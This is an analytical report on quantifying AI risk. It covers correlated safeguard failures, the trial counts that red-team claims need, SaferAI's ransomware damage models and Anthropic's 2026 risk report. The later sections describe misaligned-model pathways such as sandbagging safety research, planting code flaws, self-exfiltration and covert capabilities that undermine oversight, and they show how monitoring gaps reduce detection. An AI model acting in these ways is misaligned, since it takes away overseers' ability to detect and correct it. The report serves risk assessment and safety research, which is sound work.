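The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each safeguard fails one time in a hundred, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 100% | 100 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, the shared causes account for 10 of the 11, so making the separate failures ten times rarer would only lower the figure from 11 to 10. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, makes the general point that a relatively small common cause can dominate the combined failure probability.

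The assumption of independence matters even more when there are more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance that every safety technique fails at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. Five safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would give that probability. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a cause common to all five, the chance would be about one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher.

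Every value of β is coherent, so the developer needs evidence to justify its choice. Testing each safeguard separately doesn't provide any, because each would fail one time in a hundred whatever β was. Near misses help because they show how often the second safeguard stops what the first one missed. Of 10,000 harmful actions, 100 would get past the first safeguard. The second would then miss about 11 of those if β were 10 per cent, but only one if the safeguards were independent. The regulator should therefore score the second safeguard on the cases that the first one missed. Too few actions would get past both to score later safeguards this way, so the developer could again choose how much dependence to assume.

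Some inputs are harder than others, like the weapons request disguised as vaccine research. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this as one reason why even separately written programs fail together. Suppose one request in a hundred is so well disguised that each of two safeguards has an even chance of missing it, and each safeguard still fails one time in a hundred overall. Even if they judge each request independently, both will miss about 25 requests in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give only one.

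Knight and Leveson's classic experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently, by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that each version failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and that versions failed together so often that the experimenters rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition with AI-written programs, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, produce 48 versions from the original specification, and again found substantial common failures. It also reports that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A developer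 that uses one AI model to monitor another should therefore not assume that their failures are independent.

### How much testing a claim needs

A regulator could ask the developer to forecast how often each safeguard will fail in deliberate trials. The regulator could then score the forecast and require the developer to use the same figure in its catastrophe estimate.

If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure support a 95 per cent upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. Supporting a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fails, or about 47,000 if one does. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same bound to a failure rate of one in a billion, which takes about three billion runs without a failure.

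Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It takes 458 prompts without a harmful answer to favour a harm rate of one in 200 over one in 100 by a factor of ten. AdvBench, a public test set with 520 prompts, is large enough for that. But a clean result on all 520 prompts favours a rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't favour the lower rate by a factor of two.

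Kaur also shows that skilled testing can be far more efficient than ordinary prompts. Suppose a testing campaign draws harmful answers from 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If the campaign draws none, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer would provide when distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. This result helps a regulator tell a weak safeguard from a strong one, but it doesn't show that the strong one fails only one time in 10,000.

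Aviation engineers met these limits decades ago, because civil aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge, after watching software run for t hours without failing, should give it even odds of running for another t hours. Reaching even odds for a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure. Strong prior beliefs shorten the testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe it before the test begins. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take over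 a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

An AI developer's filter is easier to test because a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 is far less extreme and each trial takes seconds. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes practical for a slow system that testers can run much faster than in normal use. Human reviewers are harder to test. At ten minutes a case, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours, and reviewers who saw that many staged attacks would soon expect them.

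Repairs make an old test record less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures seems able to restore confidence. A developer that updates its filter every day would have 30,000 clean trials for a filter it no longer used. Long records of success with earlier products don't help much either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who sees a method succeed ten times out of ten should still give the next attempt a one in 12 chance of failing.

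One response is to limit what anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred analysts from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. As with any minimum, a developer could get round it by splitting one safeguard into several, unless the regulator had fixed the list of safeguards.

### Testing the links separately

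Testers can greatly reduce the number of trials they need by starting some of them partway through an attack, with the earlier safeguards already passed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies step-by-step tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, and the same mathematics applies to an attack that must get past several safeguards. By the paper's formula, if each of two safeguards holds in all 150 of its own trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that one attempt gets past both is one in 10,000. Supporting the same bound by testing the pair together would take 30,000 trials instead of 300.

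The saving depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rate measured in trials must be an upper limit on the rate in real use, whatever has happened before. The trials don't test this. In their counterexample, a hidden condition is present with probability r, and both steps succeed when it is present and fail otherwise. Separate tests find a success rate of r at each step, but the chance of completing both is also r, whereas multiplying the two rates gives r². If r is one in a hundred, multiplying understates the chance of completing both steps by a factor of 100.

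Even very long tests can miss a hidden cause of this kind. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that, unknown to the testers, all fail together once in ten million hours. In 100 years of testing, the testers would most likely see no joint failure. If they assumed the programs fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

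The number of attempts also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which the agent failed all ten trials at each step. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the agent's chance of completing the task is at most one in 100 over up to 169 attempts at individual steps, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten attempts. Real attackers remember what worked, so the lower number may often be more realistic.

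### From red-team results to a yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use test results to help estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

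Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each member spends per fulfilled request. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how long it takes to get a given number of requests fulfilled.

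An "uplift model" turns this time into risk:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) by making the same progress take longer. To find the assistant's contribution, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

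Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 100 days of work with an unprotected assistant and that the red team's results imply another 100 days to get past the safeguards. If 40 per cent of attackers would work for 100 days but only 5 per cent for 200, the safeguards cut the number of successful attacks to an eighth. If 20 per cent would work for 200 days, the safeguards only halve it. The red team measured the extra 100 days, but experts have to supply the percentages, along with a and D. The method therefore replaces a guess about safeguards with a measurement, but leaves other steps in the model unscored. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think such a model is generally more useful than none.

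The red team keeps working after the assistant's release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working completely, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Because the red teaming is repeated, a regulator could also have the developer forecast the results of each round and score the forecasts.

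Estimating a safeguard's strength from red-team tests assumes that the red team resembles real attackers. Testers who work for the developer or own its shares may not want to delay a launch, and others get bored. Testers also can't use illegal methods, so experts have to estimate what those would add. After release, a far larger group looks for weaknesses and can share what it finds. The AI model may also behave differently under test. Some differences make the tests too pessimistic. For example, Clymer and colleagues would hire testers more skilled than a typical novice and let them choose the easiest requests first. Littlewood and Strigini found no method for carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. A developer and its regulator would have to argue about the size of the correction without data.

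A test may also contain fewer independent trials than prompts. If testers generate 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 basic ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then one in 100 rather than one in 10,000.

### When coherence constrains the developer

Near misses and tests constrain the catastrophe estimate only if the developer must use the scored figures to calculate it. Each safeguard needs a single failure probability across pathways, levels of severity and test results, with evidence for any exception. The same goes for the probability that several safeguards fail from a common cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, adjusts the probability of a shared failure when it finds a deficiency that could have affected all of a system's redundant components, according to one of its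 reports.

The regulator must also fix the model's structure before the year's events come in. Otherwise, a developer whose reviewer missed two actions could claim afterwards that those actions belonged to a different pathway, or that the reviewer was really two safeguards. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues place a similar condition on their guarantee, which does not hold as stated if testers choose the steps, number of trials or pass mark after seeing results.

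Finally, someone other than the developer has to count the near misses, because a small change in the count can greatly change how much doubt it casts on the developer's claim. In the example, two failures among 20 actions had a probability of 1.7 per cent under that claim. If the developer could reclassify one of them as harmless, the regulator would see only one failure. The chance of at least one failure under the same claim is 18 per cent, which is too high to cast much doubt on it.

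Other industries offer two models for collecting such data. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* describes a US law, the TREAD Act, that requires carmakers to report customer complaints and warranty claims or face civil penalties of up to $15 million. The companies compile these reports, but many of the underlying complaints come from customers, who have no reason to hide a fault. Aviation has a voluntary reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration and that, according to *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, has existed for several decades. Voluntary reports can reveal hazards, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

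## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Ransomware gangs claim hundreds of victims a month, so cybercrime modellers have records that modellers of biological attacks lack. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI used such records to build the most developed AI risk models with published numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. Several parameters in these models would be hard to score, and none represents the developer's own safeguards.

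### How SaferAI builds a model

To choose scenarios, Murray and colleagues' methodology paper first combines types of attacker, target and attack method, which gives 560 possibilities in cybersecurity. It then keeps nine realistic scenarios that AI seems likely to make worse, most of which have a track record. They range from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that spy on other governments.

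The second step splits each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. It splits the chance of success further into a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

Next, the modellers estimate every figure for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test the review, they changed three of the twelve probabilities and made up reasons for the new values before sending the model to an expert. The expert objected to all three changes. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right figure.

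The fourth step uses benchmarks to account for AI. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws. The modellers link each parameter to one benchmark, though sometimes neither is a close match. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so they use Cybench, whose cryptography tasks at least give some idea of how well AI could help encrypt a victim's files.

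In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI would change each parameter. They suppose that attackers have a model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They state a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. After a discussion, they estimate again. One scenario requires 50 estimates from each expert. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part, enough for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the estimates of five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

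The last step combines the estimates. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers: a Beta distribution for probabilities, which stays between 0 and 1, and a stretched version called PERT for counts and sums of money. If a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one, the PERT mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

A range with bounds of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. Such skewed ranges are common in these models, so multiplying the most likely values usually gives a lower figure than the mean of the full distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates that distribution by repeating the same steps many thousands of times: it picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the damage.

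### From ten gangs to $102 million a year

SaferAI's fully documented example concerns gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break into companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand money. The baseline estimates, without AI, are:

| Parameter | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
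|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Getting in | 60% | 25 to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20 to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25 to 90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70 to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50 to 80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75 to 95% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% | 80 to 100% |
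| Sending the data out | 85% | 70 to 90% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 60 to 90% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The nine probabilities multiply to 0.064, and the two costs add up to about $0.8 million. The yearly damage is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million,

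from 128 successful attacks.

The figure of ten gangs comes from a smaller chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware affiliates, count some 200 of them as ten-person gangs, and assume that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of the right size. They then assume that 40 per cent of the gangs attacking such companies both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through software flaws.

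The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because gangs don't publish their failures. One estimate, based on the hours of work an attack takes, is 150 a year. A second uses convictions and victim counts, which suggest three or four successes per gang member per year. Dividing by an assumed success rate of 10 per cent gives 350. A third, based on how many attacks a gang would need for one ransom a month, also assumes a 10 per cent success rate and gives 400. The modellers settle on 200, giving most weight to the first method. The second method would have given about 550 if they had used their own success rate of 6.4 per cent.

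A regulator scoring this model would have the same difficulty, because public records cover mainly successful attacks. A developer could predict the same 128 successes from 100 attempts per gang at a 12.8 per cent success rate or from 400 at 3.2 per cent. The regulator could score the prediction of 128 but not the number of attempts or the success rate behind it, so it could not check the developer's estimate of how well the victims' defences work.

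SaferAI's own plausibility check also cannot distinguish between combinations of attempts and success rate that have the same product. The model implies ransom income of $2.1 million per gang. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at that rate, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

### Which parameters someone could score

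The table below is inferred from the kinds of data that SaferAI found and failed to find. It applies the three tests of a scorable link: the link occurs often, an outsider can observe it, and its outcome follows quickly.

| Parameter | Who could observe it | How soon | Could a forecast be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Police and threat-intelligence companies | Often years, after an arrest or leak | Only roughly |
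| Attempts per gang | Mostly the gang itself | Rarely at all | No |
| The nine steps | Security companies, on networks they monitor | Days or weeks | Partly |
| Share of victims who pay | Negotiators and companies that trace cryptocurrency | Weeks or months | Yes, with an agreed source |
| Ransom and recovery cost | Victims, insurers and survey companies | Up to a year | Yes, with an agreed source |
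| Extra damage caused by AI | Nobody directly | Never | No |

The nine steps look promising because attacks are frequent and security companies see many of them in progress. Barracuda, for instance, spotted 44 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2024 when the intruders tried to spread through the network. But companies that buy monitoring are probably better defended than those that don't, and an attempt that fails at the first step may look like routine scanning. A forecast that scores well on monitored networks could therefore be wrong about other networks.

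The share of victims who pay is among the easier parameters to observe, yet sources disagree about it. Two companies that follow ransom payments put it at about 30 per cent, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggests at least 56 per cent. If one developer forecasts 30 per cent, another forecasts 56 per cent, and the regulator scores them on 100 cases with the logarithmic rule, the developer that matches the regulator's chosen source wins by about 14 points, a likelihood ratio of roughly a million to one. The regulator would therefore have to name its source before anyone made a forecast.

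Scoring the total damage raises a different problem because SaferAI's simulation describes the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage but leaves out variation from year to year. A forecast for a particular year needs both. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would include this variation, but they didn't use one because they wanted to keep the model simple. The variation is large. Sophos found that average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

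To isolate AI's contribution, a regulator would also need to know what attackers would have achieved without AI. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to observe as criminals build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders don't notice.

### The safeguards are missing

The ransomware model has no parameter for the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypass the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. In effect, this sets the probability that safeguards fail to one. They left out a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access because even the leading AI models of the time remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They expect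 the factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

Leaving the probability of safeguard failure out of the model helps a regulator who is worried about understated risk, because a developer can't lower its estimate by claiming that its safeguards rarely fail. But a developer with excellent safeguards would get the same risk estimate as one with none, so the estimate gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

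If a developer did add the factor, damage records couldn't check it. The factor should apply only to the extra damage from AI, because ransomware exists without it:

total damage = damage without AI + chance of access × extra damage with full access

Suppose damage without AI would be $100 million and the actual total is $150 million. It might be that the AI would add $100 million without safeguards and the safeguards fail half the time, or that it would add $500 million without them and they fail one time in ten. Both fit the total, but the second implies a much greater risk if someone finds a reliable way round the safeguards.

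The total also combines the effects of every developer's models. Criminals who can't get help from one model may use another, so a developer's safeguards could work well without lowering the crime figures. To score those safeguards, a regulator would need data on the developer's own models, such as the near misses and red-team results described earlier.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, does allow for safeguards. It begins by reviewing the thresholds that AI companies set for cyber risk, most of which describe a capability in words. Anthropic's, for example, refers to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The company Magic was unusual in giving numbers, including a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's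 cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. The paper calls for quantitative thresholds and proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how close a model is to a threshold.

SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simple one that mostly multiplies values along a chain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to work out, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. The Berkeley approach includes defences and mitigations as separate nodes in the network, so evidence about them can change the overall estimate.

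Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. It puts the chance of a public jailbreak within a month at 80 per cent if they are weak and 20 per cent if they are strong. When a jailbreak appears, the probability that the safeguards are weak rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and to be coherent, the developer must also raise its catastrophe estimate. However, the developer also supplies these two conditional figures. If it had given 50 and 45 per cent instead, the same jailbreak would have raised the probability to only 53 per cent. A regulator could score these conditional forecasts only if it knew independently whether the safeguards were weak.

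Larger networks need many more of these numbers. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, unless the modeller makes simplifying assumptions. Jackson and colleagues list this growth among the approach's limitations in their workshop paper. They also note that standard networks can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

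The choice between a chain and a network also affects scoring, because two developers that model the same danger differently may not make comparable forecasts. Regulators have no agreed structure to impose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the speed of technological change.

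### Testing one part of a model

Modellers in other fields test risk models against past outcomes, as insurers do with flood records. There is no such record for catastrophic AI risk. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts in AI, cybersecurity and risk modelling, add that near misses, which might serve as a substitute, are poorly documented.

One remedy from the workshop is partial model validation, or testing single components of a risk model. In an uplift trial, for instance, researchers randomly assign novice hackers to work with or without an AI model and compare the two groups' results. They can then check the risk model's figure against the measured improvement.

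A regulator could turn this trial into a scored forecast by having the developer predict its result. SaferAI's most likely values for an attacker's chance of getting into a network are 60 per cent without AI, 66 per cent with the best AI of October 2025, and 77 per cent with AI that solves every benchmark task SaferAI's model uses. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 66 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,000 attempts in each group. To detect a rise from 60 to 77 per cent, they would need about 110 in each group.

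Adding a third group, which uses the version of the model available to the public, would also test the safeguards. Suppose people succeed 60 per cent of the time without AI, 77 per cent with an unrestricted model, and 63 per cent with the public version. The safeguards would then have removed 14 of the 17 percentage points that the unrestricted model added, or about four-fifths. This would give the regulator an observed outcome for the factor that SaferAI left out, at least for the kind of person in the trial.

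Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that trials measure only existing AI systems. Trials also provide little evidence about how many people will become attackers or how often they will try. SaferAI's experts disagreed far more about such quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. Trials would therefore test the part of the model on which the experts already disagree least.

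### Useful numbers or false precision

The best argument for putting numbers on these risks is that people can find out when a number is wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have good reason to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree.

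Smaller effects are harder to check. According to the simulated experts' estimates, moving from the AI of October 2025 to AI that solves all the benchmark tasks would raise the most likely yearly damage in the ransomware scenario from $103 million to $196 million. Ransom payments have changed by more than that difference in a single year for other reasons.

Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worthwhile when the data are so poor, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. SaferAI's results partly support these concerns. Its 5th to 95th percentile range for ransomware damage with October 2025 AI is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. Human experts estimated much larger effects from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce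 the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' suggestion that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their narrower ranges, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five parameters have 10 possible pairwise dependencies, and the ten that SaferAI's experts estimated for the ransomware scenario have 45. The method captures some of the dependence by tying the estimates to benchmark results and by drawing all values in each run from the same expert. But it doesn't let the number of gangs rise with the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

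Treating the errors in a model's parameters as independent can make its range far too narrow. If four parameters could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four errors go the same way, as they might if the experts had misjudged AI in general, the factor is 81.

Scoring offers some protection against false precision because the logarithmic rule penalises overconfidence. Suppose two developers forecast yearly damage, one with a range that spans a factor of 200 and the other with a range that spans a factor of ten. Both forecasts are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and have the same midpoint. If the outcome falls at the midpoint, the narrower forecast scores better by 0.8, but if the outcome is ten times higher than the midpoint, it scores worse by 3.6. A developer that doesn't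 know the answer therefore does better to give a wide range, provided that someone eventually measures the outcome.

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the regulator is deciding. Two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which defence would prevent the most, and Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement useful evidence. But a ranking of defences isn't enough to decide whether a developer's risk is below a fixed limit. That decision requires an upper bound on the risk, and the workshop paper suggests that many current methods produce something closer to a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

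## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

SaferAI's models of cybercrime contain many numbers but no term for a developer's own safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes its safeguards in its *Risk Report* (2026) but rates them, and nearly everything else, with words such as "low" and "very unlikely" rather than numbers. Even so, the report's section on misalignment appears to be the closest thing to a decomposed risk model that any developer has published.

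Anthropic released the report on 14 August. Its 186 pages describe the company's models as of 15 July and cover four risks: misalignment, AI that automates AI research, familiar chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four risk ratings had worsened since Anthropic's first such report in February, though neither had risen above "low".

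### How Anthropic splits the risk

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a single computation. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The computation need not leave any visible trace. Honest mistakes don't count, so the total would exclude a disaster that began with careless coding.

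The total risk is the catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from such computations after its safeguards have done their work. The main argument concerns two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. The first split is

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. For instance, a model might hold back effort on safety research, plant flaws in code, copy itself out of the company, or distort a government's decisions. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises by accident but does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI introduced on purpose.

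Anthropic then splits the covered risk:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while the context-dependent kind appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown categories include only severe misalignment, meaning the kind that could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Finally, Anthropic factors each category into three terms:

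risk = chance that it is present × harm if present × share of harm not mitigated

The last term plays the part of the safeguard failure probability. Anthropic's ratings are:

| Category | Chance that it is present | Harm if present | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
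| Unknown context-dependent | Low, for presence and harm together (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |
| Uncovered pathways | Low overall (Claim 7) | | |
| Engineered | Low overall (Claim 8) | | |

Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities. They are true by definition and help only if someone can estimate the terms, but they do show where the argument is weak. In the second row, for example, harm has no rating and mitigation is only "somewhat likely", so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

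The equations also let readers check whether the ratings are consistent. A sum can't be smaller than any of its parts, so if engineered risk is "low", the total can't be "very low", as Mowshowitz noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose "low" for the total because recent incidents had made it less certain, so the published ratings are consistent. If it had published "very low", a regulator could hardly have objected, because Anthropic could have replied that "low" covers a wide range.

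Claim 7, that the eight pathways are enough, has the least support. Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about what could go wrong and has an answer for each pathway. Mowshowitz objects that a developer prepares for the dangers it has listed, so its success with those is poor evidence about dangers it hasn't listed. As the worked example showed, leaving out a pathway lowers the total without making it incoherent, and here a sincere developer could leave one out by accident.

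### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 isn't in the table because it isn't about any single term. The claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control them. Anthropic's evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of the skills they would need to do this.

Most of the other claims rely on Anthropic not having seen something. It hasn't seen severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, in its alignment tests or in internal use, so it concludes that there probably isn't any. That inference is sound only if Anthropic would have seen such misalignment if it existed.

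Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned. Testing would reveal this 95 per cent of the time in a model without covert capabilities, but only 10 per cent of the time in a model with them. If testing finds nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned after all is:

| Chance that the model has covert capabilities | Chance that it is misaligned after a clean test |
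|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 9.1% |

If we were certain the model had covert capabilities, the clean test result would be almost worthless. Even a one in ten chance that it has them nearly triples the remaining risk.

Covert capabilities would also weaken mitigation, which makes them a shared cause of failure. Suppose mitigation fails 10 per cent of the time without them and 90 per cent with them. If the chance of covert capabilities is one in ten, mitigation fails 18 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying that by 1.5 per cent gives a risk of about 0.3 per cent. But covert capabilities are more likely when misalignment has survived testing. In those cases their probability is 67 per cent, mitigation fails 63 per cent of the time, and the risk is 0.9 per cent, more than three times as high.

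Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 on the same grounds, arguing that if nobody noticed pervasive misalignment, nobody is likely to have mitigated it. Anthropic partly addresses this by calling mitigation only "somewhat likely" in that row. It also lists a mistake about covert capabilities among the report's limitations and, according to Mowshowitz, accepts that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

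One of the report's own checks also depends on Claim 1. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The model found the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reports that Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. Such criticism is useful whatever its source, but the model's favorable findings should give little reassurance to anyone who doubts Claim 1.

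Claim 5 contains a smaller chain, which covers most kinds of harm from internal use. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts to cause harm, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the harm. Suppose there are ten attempts, 80 per cent of activity is monitored, and monitoring catches 30 per cent of the attempts it covers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 94 per cent. But if the unmonitored 20 per cent consists of whole systems, and all ten attempts happen on one system, the chance is only 78 per cent, and more attempts could not raise it above 80 per cent.

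Gaps in monitoring tend to span whole systems. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the report, that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Which terms could have been forecasts

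Anthropic published its two reports six months apart, so a natural test is whether a term could produce a result before the next report. Anthropic didn't mark which terms pass this test. The table below applies the tests used earlier for the ransomware model.

| Term or claim | Could six months test it? | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of known misalignment | Yes | Number of incidents in testing and internal use |
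| Harm from known misalignment | For lesser harms | Damage to outsiders' systems |
| Share not mitigated (Claim 5) | Partly | How soon monitoring flags an incident |
| Covert capabilities (Claim 1) | Partly | An outsider's repeat of the tests, or results for the next model |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Only if someone finds it | A new form that investigators discover |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Only if someone finds it | The same |
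| Uncovered pathways | Partly | An incident that fits none of the eight |
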